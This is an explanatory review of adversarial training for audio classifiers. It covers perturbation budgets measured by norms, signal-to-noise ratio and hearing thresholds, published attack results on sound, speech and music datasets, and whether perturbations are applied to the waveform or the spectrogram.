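# Adversarial training for audio classifiers: perturbation budgets, choice of attack, and augmentation such as CutMix

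## Audio classifiers, adversarial examples and the training objective

An audio classifier is a program that labels sound recordings, for example by the kind of noise in a street, the word someone has spoken, or the species of bird calling in a forest. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training on labelled examples. Someone who knows the parameters can compute a very small change to a recording, often too quiet to hear, that makes the network give a wrong label. Adversarial training is one of the main defences. The developer repeatedly computes such changes against the current version of the network during training, and trains it to give the right label despite them.

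The method grew up in image classification, and most of the evidence about it still comes from there.

### From a recording to class scores

A computer stores a four-second clip of a siren as a waveform, a list of T sample values that usually lie between -1 and 1. At 16,000 samples per second, T is 64,000. Some networks take this list directly as input, but most take a log-mel spectrogram, a time-by-frequency table of sound energy on a logarithmic scale.

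*AST* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021) describes a typical conversion. A window of 25 milliseconds (400 samples) slides along the waveform in steps of 10 milliseconds. Within each window, a Fourier transform measures how much energy the sound has at each frequency. A bank of 128 filters sums this energy into bands that are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. A logarithm then compresses the range of values. A recording of t seconds gives a table of 128 rows and 100t columns, so the siren becomes a table of 128 by 400, or 51,200 numbers.

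Their network, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, cuts the table into overlapping 16-by-16 squares (468 for this clip) and turns each into a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve layers combine the vectors, and a final layer gives each class a score. If each clip has only one label, the network predicts the class with the highest score. Convolutional networks, the older design, slide small learned filters over the table as if it were a picture.

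The 128-band table at 16,000 samples per second is still in use, for instance in *Evaluating CNN with Stacked Feature Representations and Audio Spectrogram Transformer Models* (2026), but Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) use 256 bands at 32,000 samples per second in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*. Under their settings, the same siren would be a table of about 256 by 500. They also rescale the values by a fixed mean and standard deviation before passing them to the network. A reported change of "0.1" may therefore represent quite different amounts of sound in different papers.

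Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the network's scores are. The usual loss for single-label tasks is cross-entropy. If the network gives "siren" a probability of 0.93 on this clip, the loss is about 0.07; if the probability drops to 0.02, the loss rises to about 3.9. Training uses calculus to find which way to move each parameter so that the loss falls. Attackers carry the same calculation back through the network and the spectrogram to the waveform, to find which way to move each of the 64,000 samples so that the loss rises.

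### The datasets

Four collections of recordings come up again and again in this research.

*Release of UrbanSound* (Salamon, 2014) announced UrbanSound8K, which holds 8,732 street recordings of at most four seconds in ten classes. These include siren, dog bark, drilling and air conditioner, according to soundata, a Python library for loading sound datasets. ESC-50 is smaller and more varied, with 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes, from crying babies to chainsaws. Piczak, in *ESC-50*, reports 81.3% accuracy for humans and 98.25% for the best network listed. He also warns that some source recordings had already been processed in ways that may differ by class, mostly by cutting their frequency range, so a network could score well partly by detecting traces of that processing.

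Speech Commands (Warden, 2018) contains 105,829 recordings of single words, each a second long or less, covering 35 words and 2,618 speakers. BirdSet (Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues, 2024) is by far the largest of the four. Its training set has about 520,000 recordings of nearly 10,000 bird species, over 6,800 hours in all. Most were made by people pointing a microphone at one bird, while the test recordings come from fixed microphones that pick up several species at once, along with wind and traffic. A BirdSet network is therefore always tested on sound unlike its training data, and a test clip can have several correct labels.

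### Adversarial examples

Let x be a recording with correct label y. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to make an adversarial example x + δ, which a person would still label y but the network labels differently. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because the network must give a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. For example, targeted perturbations in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) made a network label an UrbanSound8K siren as an air conditioner and a recording of children playing as a dog bark.

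Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's design and all its parameters, so can compute exact gradients (the directions described above). A black-box attacker can only submit recordings and see the outputs. Heinrich and colleagues acknowledge that black-box attacks are often closer to what a real attacker could do. Researchers studying defences still mostly assume a white-box attacker as a precaution, because parameters can leak and a defence that depends on keeping them secret is weak.

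In an early study, *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019) showed that classifiers of everyday sounds are vulnerable to adversarial examples. They tested five networks that entrants in a public competition had released. Four read log-mel spectrograms and one read the waveform, and their test accuracy before the attacks ranged from 81% to 90%. The team ran untargeted white-box attacks on each network using 246 recordings, six from each of 41 classes, and also tested white noise for comparison. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the energy of the recording relative to that of the perturbation, so a higher SNR means a quieter perturbation.

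| Perturbation | SNR | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 20.0 dB | 21.1% |
| FGSM, a one-step gradient attack | 20.0 dB | 31.1% |
| DeepFool, a many-step attack | 41.8 dB | 99.99% |
| Carlini and Wagner, a many-step attack | 46.2 dB | 99.5% |

The perturbation has about a tenth of the recording's amplitude at 20 dB and about a two-hundredth at 46 dB, where it still changed the label almost every time.

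A rough calculation helps explain how such quiet perturbations can change a classifier's output. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the 64,000 samples, where some weights are w and the others are −w. Random noise that moves each sample up or down by ε typically shifts the score by only about 253εw (253 is the square root of 64,000), because most of the effects cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction for each sample so that nothing cancels, which shifts the score by 64,000εw with an equally loud perturbation. Real networks are only roughly linear. The table gives some idea of how roughly, since FGSM, which chooses its directions this way in a single step, beat white noise by only ten percentage points. The attacks that succeeded almost every time recomputed the gradient after each small step.

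The study also found that changing a label from cello to violin took about as much perturbation as changing it to snare drum, so the errors did not reflect how similar the instruments sound. Fewer than 10% of the perturbations computed against one network also fooled a second, and the network that read waveforms was almost immune to those computed against spectrogram networks. An attacker who has to guess at the parameters therefore does much worse, at least with attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. But keeping the parameters secret is not much of a defence, because an attacker can also estimate gradients by sending in many slightly different recordings.

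### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here D is the source of labelled examples, L is the loss and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss for given parameters. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses the parameters that make this worst-case loss smallest on average. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025), a study of networks that recognise emotion in music, applies the same formula to audio, with S containing all perturbations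 of size at most ε in a chosen norm.

The formula is appealing because it does not assume a particular attack. If the maximum loss over S is small for a recording, no perturbation in S can fool the network on that recording, whatever method the attacker uses. But nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network. A practical attack finds some damaging perturbation, and a worse one may exist.

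To improve θ, the developer computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed recording, treating the perturbation as fixed even though the worst perturbation changes with θ. By Danskin's theorem, this still gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls, provided the loss is smooth and the perturbation is the worst one. Neither condition holds exactly for common networks, but Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway and found that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

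Their image results show why the method caught on. A network trained in the ordinary way on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, classified 99.2% of the digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. The adversarially trained network still classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, adversarial training gave only 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step attack. Network size also mattered, since some small networks trained against a strong attack assigned every image to one class, although ordinary training had worked for them.

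Any protection the objective gives is limited to perturbations inside S. *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal, 2020) tested this on ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K. Adversarial training forced attackers to use larger perturbations, but the fooling rate could still exceed 90% when the attacker's budget was unlimited.

### The training loop

In practice the developer alternates between attack and training:

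1. Draw a batch of labelled recordings from the training data.
2. Hold the parameters θ fixed and search, for each recording, for a perturbation δ in S that raises the loss.
3. Add δ to the recording and leave the label as it was.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed batch. Some recipes also count the loss on the original batch.
5. Change θ by one gradient step that lowers this loss.
6. Discard the perturbations and return to step 1, since the next attack must fit the new parameters.

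Published audio recipes vary this loop a lot. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, each batch goes through ordinary training, then the attack and a second round of training, but only in every nth pass over the data. Heinrich and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss for differences between the scores for the original and perturbed recordings. The search in step 2 takes the most computation. A seven-step attack, which Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR10, needs seven gradient computations before the one that updates the network.

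The loop leaves the developer four choices. The first is the budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed, and the norm used to measure it. The second is whether that limit applies to the waveform or to the spectrogram. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine audio with other inputs, limits the change to each waveform sample, while Heinrich and colleagues limit the change to each entry of the rescaled spectrogram. The third is the attack, which can search for the perturbation in one step or many. The fourth is the data in the step 1 batch, which can be plain recordings or altered ones. CutMix, for example, replaces a piece of one recording with a piece of another.

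### Random noise and generative adversarial networks

Developers often add random noise to training recordings, which takes less computation than adversarial training. This replaces the maximum over δ in the objective with an average over random δ, which is much weaker, as the calculation with the 64,000 samples shows. Random noise hardly ever matches the few directions in which every small change pushes the score the same way, so the network is trained on almost no examples of them.

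The bird experiments of Heinrich and colleagues offer a test, because their ordinary training already included background noise, coloured noise, masking of parts of the spectrogram, and mixtures of recordings. They then attacked the networks' internal representation of the sound, with a budget of 0.05 on the rescaled spectrogram. On a scale from 0 (complete loss of performance) to 1 (no loss), their prototype-based network, AudioProtoPNet, scored 0.02 after ordinary training and 0.56 after adversarial training with the same noise and mixing. Part of the gain may come from perturbing the network's parameters during training, which the adversarial training also included. When attacks with the same budget targeted the class scores instead, every network scored below 0.01.

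Generative adversarial networks (GANs) serve a different purpose from adversarial training, although in their original form they also use a min-max objective. In a GAN, a generator produces artificial data, such as sounds or pictures, and a discriminator learns to distinguish it from real data. The two networks are trained against each other, usually to obtain the generator. Adversarial training as described here involves only one network, the classifier, and the attack computes perturbations from scratch for each batch.

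## The size of a perturbation: norms and signal-to-noise ratio

The developer defines the set S in the training objective by choosing a measure of perturbation size and a budget ε. If the budget is very small, the network learns to resist changes that would rarely have fooled it. If it is very large, the attacker can drown out the siren, and training then teaches the network to label recordings "siren" when nobody could hear one.

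### Two norms and a ratio

A perturbation δ of a waveform is a list of T numbers, one for each sample. Its ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among them:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

For a waveform of four samples, the perturbation δ = (0.01, −0.02, 0, 0.02) has an ℓ2 norm of 0.03 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.02.

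An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each sample separately, so the attacker can change every sample by the maximum amount. *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) describes an early attack on spoken commands that changed only the eight least significant bits of 16-bit samples. On a waveform scaled between -1 and 1, that is an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.008. An ℓ2 budget caps the total energy of the perturbation (the sum of squares), which the attacker can spread evenly or concentrate in one place.

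Neither norm takes the recording into account. The signal-to-noise ratio does:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) gives the formula in this form. *SirenAttack* (2019), which presents an attack on speech and sound classifiers, uses ten times the logarithm of the ratio of powers, where power is the average of the squared samples. The two formulas give the same number because T cancels in the ratio and the logarithm of a number's square is twice the logarithm of the number.

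Each 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude, and each 6 dB is roughly a factor of two. At 0 dB the perturbation is as strong as the recording, and below 0 dB it is stronger.

### From decibels to a budget

Rearranging the formula gives the largest ℓ2 norm that a perturbation can have at a chosen SNR:

$$\varepsilon=\|x\|_2\cdot 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$$

The norm of a recording depends on its loudness and length. A clip's root mean square (RMS), the usual measure of its average level, is its ℓ2 norm divided by √T. The four-second siren has 64,000 samples, so if its RMS is 0.1, its norm is 0.1 × √64,000 ≈ 25.3. If an attacker must keep the SNR at 20 dB or higher, the perturbation's norm can be at most a tenth of that, so ε = 2.53.

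An ℓ∞ budget also implies a minimum SNR. If no sample moves by more than ε∞, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is at most ε∞√T, and it reaches that value when every sample moves by the full amount. The recording's norm is RMS × √T, so the length cancels:

$$\mathrm{SNR}\;\ge\;20\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}{\varepsilon_\infty}$$

For the siren, the conversions are as follows.

| Minimum SNR | Perturbation's RMS as a share of the siren's | ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ budget that guarantees this SNR |
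|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1/10 | 2.53 | 0.01 |
| 30 dB | about 1/32 | 0.80 | 0.0032 |
| 40 dB | 1/100 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

FGSM normally moves every sample by the full amount, so its SNR is the lowest the budget allows. Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, attacked networks that identify a speaker from read speech. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.002 gave a mean SNR of about 30 dB for both FGSM and the many-step attack PGD, which implies that a typical clip had an RMS of about 0.06. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, produced perturbations about 30 dB quieter, so an attack's SNR can be far above the minimum implied by the budget.

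In each row of the table, the ℓ2 budget allows every perturbation that the ℓ∞ budget allows and many others, including some that change a few samples a great deal. Jati and colleagues trained a network on PGD perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.002. It identified 43% of the clips correctly under a 100-step attack with the same budget, but only 9% under Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack. They suggest that training with the ℓ∞ norm caused the difference. That may be part of the reason, but the ℓ2 attack had no fixed budget, so the perturbations in the two tests were not matched in size.

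They also report that the ℓ2 attack's perturbations averaged about 75 dB. At the speech level estimated above, such a perturbation has an RMS of about a third of the smallest step a 16-bit file can store. Saving the attacked clip in that format would round away much of the perturbation, unless the attack had concentrated it in a few samples.

If a developer uses the same ℓ2 budget of 2.53 for a whole dataset, the minimum SNR for the siren is still 20 dB. A copy of the siren recorded ten times quieter has a norm of only 2.53, so its minimum SNR is 0 dB. The attacker could then silence the clip by choosing δ = −x, and the network would have to learn to classify silence as a siren. A clip that is equally loud but five times longer than the siren has a norm √5 times larger, so its minimum SNR is 27 dB, and the strongest perturbation allowed is, on average, less than half as strong as the siren's.

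Under an ℓ∞ budget, the minimum SNR depends on a clip's loudness but not its length. With ε∞ = 0.01, the minimum is 20 dB for the siren and again 0 dB for the quiet copy. SNR can therefore vary widely between clips, which a mean such as the 30 dB for read speech does not show.

### The case for SNR

Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers*, argue that SNR is a more natural measure than a norm for audio, and that it is equivalent to the ℓ2 norm for assessing perturbations. They then use it in experiments with adversarial training. With its premises spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

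1. The same noise matters more in a quiet recording than in a loud one, so the size of a perturbation should be relative to the recording.
2. Recordings of the same class differ in loudness for reasons that have nothing to do with the label, such as the distance to the microphone and its volume setting.
3. A fixed norm budget ignores these differences. The SNR stays the same if someone turns the volume of the recording and the perturbation up together, or if both go on for longer at the same level.
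4. The norm of any given clip is a known number, so a minimum SNR for that clip is the same condition as a maximum ℓ2 norm. Developers can keep their ℓ2 attacks and only need to recompute ε for each clip.
5. Every perturbation has an SNR, whichever norm limited it, so researchers can compare ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on one scale.

The equivalence in step 4 holds exactly for each clip, so requiring an SNR of at least 20 dB allows the same perturbations as requiring an ℓ2 norm of at most a tenth of the recording's. Across a dataset, a minimum SNR corresponds to a single ε only if all the clips have the same norm, as they would if the developer first brought them to the same length and RMS. Otherwise, ε differs between clips, and the set S in the training objective becomes S(x), which is larger for recordings with larger norms. Training against "ℓ2 perturbations" may therefore involve quite different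 sets in two different papers. By the same conversion, a proof that no perturbation below some ℓ2 norm can change a clip's label also shows that no perturbation above the corresponding SNR can.

The same equivalence limits SNR. Within one clip, SNR is the ℓ2 norm on a logarithmic scale, so it has all the norm's weaknesses. Its only advantage is that it adjusts for differences in signal level between clips. Using decibels does not by itself provide this adjustment. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* replaces the norm with a sound pressure level, 20 log10 of the perturbation's RMS, as a more realistic measure of audible noise. For clips of a fixed length, this ranks perturbations in the same order as the ℓ2 norm, and it does not compare them with the recording.

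Premise 1 also does not hold for every attacker. A universal perturbation is a single sound that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every recording, so it cannot adapt to each clip's loudness. For example, a loudspeaker hidden in a street may play the perturbation at the same volume whether traffic is loud or quiet. A fixed ε describes such attackers better, and quiet recordings are easier for them to attack. However, a developer who trains with a fixed ε must still handle clips in which the perturbation can wipe out the sound, and I know of no good label for those. Adding a minimum SNR to the fixed ε would at least exclude them.

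Speech recognition evaluations already use SNR budgets. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, a set of test results for attacks and defences, lists attacks at 20, 30 and 40 dB. Stating the SNR makes the energy of two attacks comparable, but the damage depends on how the attacker uses that energy. At 30 dB, an untargeted PGD attack raised the undefended recogniser's word error rate from 0.10 to 0.46, while the Kenansville attack raised it only to 0.11.

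### Hard cases

Suppose a four-second clip contains a half-second dog bark and is otherwise silent. If the bark has an RMS of 0.1, the norm of the clip is 8.9, and an SNR limit of 20 dB corresponds to a perturbation budget of 0.89. An attacker could put the whole budget into a tenth of a second of the silence, producing a burst of noise only 13 dB quieter than the bark, with no other sound to mask it. The SNR of the clip would still be 20 dB. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 prevents the burst but allows a steady hiss throughout the silence. One remedy is to compute the SNR over short stretches of the clip and give each stretch its own budget, so that silent stretches get none.

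A click is an even more extreme case. With the siren's budget of 2.53, an attacker could take six consecutive samples near zero and set them to 1, the loudest possible value. The ℓ2 norm of this perturbation is √6, or 2.45, which is within the budget. It would be a sharp click lasting less than half a millisecond, whereas a perturbation of the same ℓ2 norm spread over the four seconds would be a soft hiss. The SNR is 20.3 dB for both. Here the ℓ∞ norm is clearly the better measure, since it is 1 for the click and about 0.01 for an evenly spread hiss.

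An SNR budget can also be too strict if the aim is to allow every perturbation that listeners cannot hear. A loud sound makes it hard to hear quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect known as masking. Noise close in pitch to a loud siren may be inaudible at an SNR where noise two octaves higher would be obvious. An SNR budget treats the two alike, so a limit that excludes the higher noise also excludes the noise near the siren's pitch.

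These cases are evidence against SNR as a measure of what people can hear, but they matter much less for adversarial training, which only requires that the original label still be correct. A recording of a dog barking before a burst of noise should still be labelled as a dog. *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification* (Prinz and Flexer, 2020) describes FGSM perturbations with an average SNR of −7.7 dB, more than twice the amplitude of the music, as clearly audible, but says that the instruments were still recognisable. Only at −24.8 dB were the sounds too distorted to be meaningful. People can therefore still label a recording correctly with much more noise than it takes for them to notice that the recording isn't clean.

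A more serious problem for training is a label that depends on a faint part of the recording. Suppose a forest microphone picks up loud wind and a bird call 20 dB weaker. The wind supplies nearly all the clip's energy, so a budget of 20 dB lets the attacker subtract the call completely, leaving only wind and making the label wrong. The test recordings in BirdSet are roughly like this. For such clips, a safe budget would have to depend on the energy of the call alone, which the developer usually does not know. CutMix can cause a similar problem by joining a loud clip to a quiet one.

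### What listeners can hear

Papers on audio attacks commonly use a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB as the threshold above which a perturbation counts as inaudible. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) states that noise is imperceptible at 20 dB or more, and cites *SirenAttack*. But *SirenAttack*, which attributes the figure to the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, states only that imperceptible noise needs an SNR of at least 20 dB. On that wording, 20 dB is necessary but may not be sufficient. In the listening test in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, most listeners who heard pairs of original and attacked music clips mentioned a "small background noise", though it did not affect which genre they heard.

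The threshold also looks too low when compared with everyday sounds. Vadillo and Santana say a person talking is roughly 30 dB louder than the ambient noise of a quiet room. Noise 20 dB below a voice is therefore about 10 dB louder than the room, and should be easy to notice whenever the speaker pauses.

A figure of about 40 dB has better support. Prinz and Flexer attacked a network that distinguishes 12 kinds of instrument and singing, and published the resulting sounds. They found perturbations around 40 dB hardly perceptible, or perceptible only as faint high-frequency noise, while those from a PGD attack, which averaged 16.5 dB, were noticeable. This is their own description, not the result of a formal listening test, but most of their clips are isolated notes or single instruments, which do little to mask a perturbation.

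Automatic quality scores for speech are consistent with this. Jati and colleagues used PESQ, an algorithm that compares a degraded recording with the original and predicts how people would rate it, on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5. At an SNR of about 40 dB, the attacked speech scored above 4, yet the strongest attack reduced the network's accuracy from 94% to 0%.

Vadillo and Santana ran an experiment with 18 listeners. They attacked a network trained on Speech Commands with universal perturbations, each designed to fool it on every recording of one class, such as the word "left". Every perturbation had an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Speech researchers usually compare the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording, which is a relative version of the ℓ∞ norm, and accept anything at −32 dB or lower. (Lower values mean quieter perturbations, the reverse of SNR.) In 11 of the 12 classes, about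 90% or more of the attacked clips met this standard.

The listeners heard the original and the attacked clip, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Loudness of the original clip | Correct answers (36 trials each) |
|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% |
| Medium | 91.7% |
| High | 55.6% |

Vadillo and Santana conclude that the conventional measures are unreliable, which is fair for the peak measure and its threshold. But the table is also good evidence for comparing the perturbation with the recording. The norm budget was the same throughout, yet the perturbations ranged from obvious to undetectable depending on the loudness of the clip. A rough calculation, assuming the perturbations used their full budget, puts their average amplitude at about 0.0008. That is less than about 22 dB below the quiet clips, 22 to 42 dB below the medium ones, and more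 than 42 dB below the loud ones. So listeners stopped hearing the perturbations at about the level that Prinz and Flexer describe as hardly perceptible. However, with only 36 trials at each loudness, the true rate for loud clips could be anywhere from 38% to 72%, so some listeners may still have heard something.

A measure taken over the whole clip also doesn't show where in the clip the noise is. Vadillo and Santana split each recording into the spoken word, defined as the continuous stretch with 95% of the energy, and the background around it. In about half of the cases, the perturbation's average level in the background was within 20 dB of the recording's. One clip on their page of sound examples, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, just meets the −32 dB standard as a whole but reaches only −7 dB in the background.

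The perturbations did not stop people from understanding the words. Across 216 answers, listeners misidentified nine clean clips and four attacked ones. But the attacked clips sounded less natural to them. They gave one of the two highest naturalness ratings to 33% of the attacked clips, compared with 65.5% of the clean ones. *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (University of the Basque Country, 2021) reports that a later version of the study in *Computers & Security*, with 36 people, came to the same conclusion about the conventional measures. In the same article, Vadillo says that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures.

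In a much larger listening study, on music, SNR matched listeners' judgements only weakly, but so did the other existing measures. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, asked 200 volunteers to judge 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips. SNR had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with their similarity ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.26 with their choices between two altered versions. Most of the other measures did better, but the best existing one reached only 0.44.

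However, the alterations included changes in pitch of up to five semitones, changes in speed of up to 20%, and compression of the difference between loud and quiet passages. SNR compares two waveforms sample by sample, so it cannot measure such changes sensibly. Even a delay too short to notice can make SNR misleading. If a steady 1,000 Hz tone starts half a millisecond late, every sample is the negative of the original, which gives an SNR of −6 dB for two tones that sound the same. None of the alterations came from an attack on a network, either. The low correlations show that SNR is a poor general measure of musical similarity. Testing how well it ranks small added perturbations, which adversarial training usually deals with, would require a separate analysis of the clips with added noise.

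### Hearing thresholds as a budget

The main alternative is to model hearing directly. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr et al., 2021) describes three effects that make sounds inaudible. In a quiet room, people hear a sound only if it reaches a minimum level, which is much higher for very low and very high frequencies. A loud tone raises this minimum for nearby frequencies. After a loud sound, the ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover before it can pick up a quieter sound at the same frequency. A loud sound also slightly masks quieter sounds that come just before it.

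MP3 compression uses such effects to decide which parts of a recording it can discard. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the same thresholds to decide where an attack could add noise. They reject SNR because it does not represent the noise that people perceive. Their budget has a separate limit for each moment t and frequency k:

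$$D(t,k)\le H(t,k)\quad\text{for all } t,k$$

Here D is the level of the change in decibels and H is the hearing threshold computed from the original recording. This handles all three audibility cases above. The limit is very low in the silence after the bark once the ear has recovered, a click exceeds the limit at many frequencies, and the limit is high for noise close in pitch to the siren.

The attack worked much less well under strict thresholds. Its goal was to make a speech recogniser transcribe a chosen sentence, and the word error rate measures how far the transcript was from that sentence. The rate was about 2% without thresholds, 36% when the attack could exceed them by 20 dB, and 138% when it could not exceed them at all. The rate can pass 100% because extra words also count as errors. Making a recogniser output a whole sentence is much harder than changing one label, so an attack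 on a sound classifier might not need to exceed the thresholds by as much.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, had more success by working in two stages. Their attack first finds a perturbation with a small ℓ∞ norm that produces the chosen sentence. It then drops the norm limit and adds a penalty to the loss for every frequency at which the perturbation rises above the masking threshold:

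$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta)=\frac{1}{\lfloor N/2\rfloor+1}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\max\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}$$

In this formula, N is the length of the analysis window (2,048 samples), p̄ is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, and θ is the recording's masking threshold at that frequency. A perturbation below the threshold adds nothing to the penalty, however much energy it has. The attack increases the weight of the penalty while the recogniser keeps producing the chosen sentence, and reduces it when the recogniser stops doing so.

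The attack succeeded on all 1,000 test recordings. In a listening study with 80 online participants, people judged the original and attacked clips identical 76% of the time, compared with 24% for an earlier attack that limited only the ℓ∞ norm and 85% when the same clip was played twice. Using a hearing model therefore hides a perturbation clearly better than limiting only its ℓ∞ norm, though listeners could still detect some of the perturbations. The study did not compare the hearing model with an attack at a fixed SNR.

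For adversarial training, the hearing model is much less convenient than an ℓ2 budget. If a perturbation exceeds that budget, the developer can multiply it by ε/‖δ‖2. Hearing thresholds have no such simple correction, because the analysis windows overlap and each sample affects many frequencies at once. Qin and colleagues found it difficult to minimise the penalty directly without first limiting the size of the perturbation, so their attack has two stages. Adversarial training would have to repeat a similar process for every batch.

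Inaudibility may also not be the right limit. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that nothing restricts the size of a real attacker's perturbation, since the attacker could replace the whole recording. They use the hearing model for defence, removing inaudible parts of the sound before a speech recogniser processes it. The attacker then has to make audible changes, and 355 listeners could easily tell the resulting clips from clean ones. This defence helps a classifier that runs unattended less, because nobody is listening for the changes. Its developer has reason to train against audible perturbations too, as long as they leave the label correct.

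Liu and colleagues did use a perceptual budget for adversarial training. They trained a network to place music clips that people should hear as similar close together in a space of 128 dimensions. The distance between two clips in that space then served as the size of a perturbation, in place of a norm of the waveform. Its rank correlation with listeners' choices was 0.65 on clips held back from training. For classifying music by genre, they measured accuracy against the worst of several perceptual attacks:

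| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial, with a norm budget on the waveform | 80.5% | 33.0% |
| Adversarial, with the learned distance | 81.8% | 46.5% |

The gain of 13.5 percentage points over the norm budget is large, but the classifier trained with the learned distance also had a different input, the 128-dimensional representation. Earlier training had already made that representation less sensitive to many of the same kinds of alteration. A fairer test of the budget would give both classifiers the same input and change only the limit on the perturbation.

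## Where the perturbation is applied: waveform, spectrogram or filter

A norm and a budget ε define the set S only once the developer has chosen which numbers the norm applies to. For a siren with an RMS of 0.1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 on the waveform allows an SNR as low as 20 dB. On a log-mel spectrogram with natural logarithms, the same budget lets the energy in each entry change by about 1%. An attacker who used the full budget to make the siren louder would produce a perturbation with an SNR of 46 dB.

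There is no fixed conversion factor between the two budgets. Multiplying every sample by −1 gives an SNR of −6 dB, as with the delayed tone, but leaves the spectrogram unchanged because it records energy, which doesn't depend on sign.

A perturbation that is small in the waveform can also be large in the log spectrogram. In the four-second clip with a half-second dog bark, the "silence" might really be a faint background with an RMS of 0.0001. If the attacker adds a steady hiss with an RMS of 0.001, the SNR is 31 dB. The hiss changes the log energies in the loudest bands of the bark by 0.02 or less, but raises those in the background by about 4.6, a hundredfold increase in energy. A spectrogram budget large enough to allow this hiss would also let the attacker make the bark 20 dB quieter.

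Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* that a robustness proof covering a ball around the log-mel features does not cover any particular ball around the waveform, because the transform is nonlinear and cannot be inverted. Their figures also show the effect of clip length. At the same waveform radius, the median SNR was 84 dB for one-second Speech Commands clips and 91 dB for five-second ESC-50 clips.

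Training on spectrogram perturbations, as Heinrich and colleagues do, still gives some protection against waveform attacks. A network that is robust to every spectrogram change of up to ε is also robust to any waveform change that keeps the spectrogram within ε of the original. But a little noise in a quiet part of the recording is enough to change the spectrogram by more than ε.

### Spectrograms that match no sound

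An attacker who changes a spectrogram directly can also create one that no recording could produce. For example, with 25-millisecond windows and 10-millisecond steps, a loud column cannot sit between two silent ones, because any sound in the middle window would also appear in at least one of its neighbours.

*Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) dealt with this in an early attack on music classifiers. The networks took as input the magnitudes from a short-time Fourier transform (STFT), the windowed transform that comes before the mel filters. A magnitude spectrogram leaves out phase, which is each frequency's position in its cycle. After each gradient step, the attack set negative magnitudes to zero, combined the magnitudes with the original recording's phases, converted the result to a waveform, and computed the spectrogram again. At an average SNR of 23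 dB, the attack reduced a genre classifier's accuracy from 49% to chance.

They also tried adversarial training, with discouraging results. For a fully connected network, clean accuracy fell from 63% to 55%, while accuracy under attack rose only from 3% to 6%. For a convolutional network, clean accuracy fell from 63% to 56% and accuracy under attack stayed at 21%. This was hardly a fair test of the method, because the training perturbations came from a single gradient step on the spectrogram, without the correction that makes the result match a sound, and the evaluation attack had practically no size limit. The SNR at which the attack succeeded is a more informative measure, but it also barely changed.

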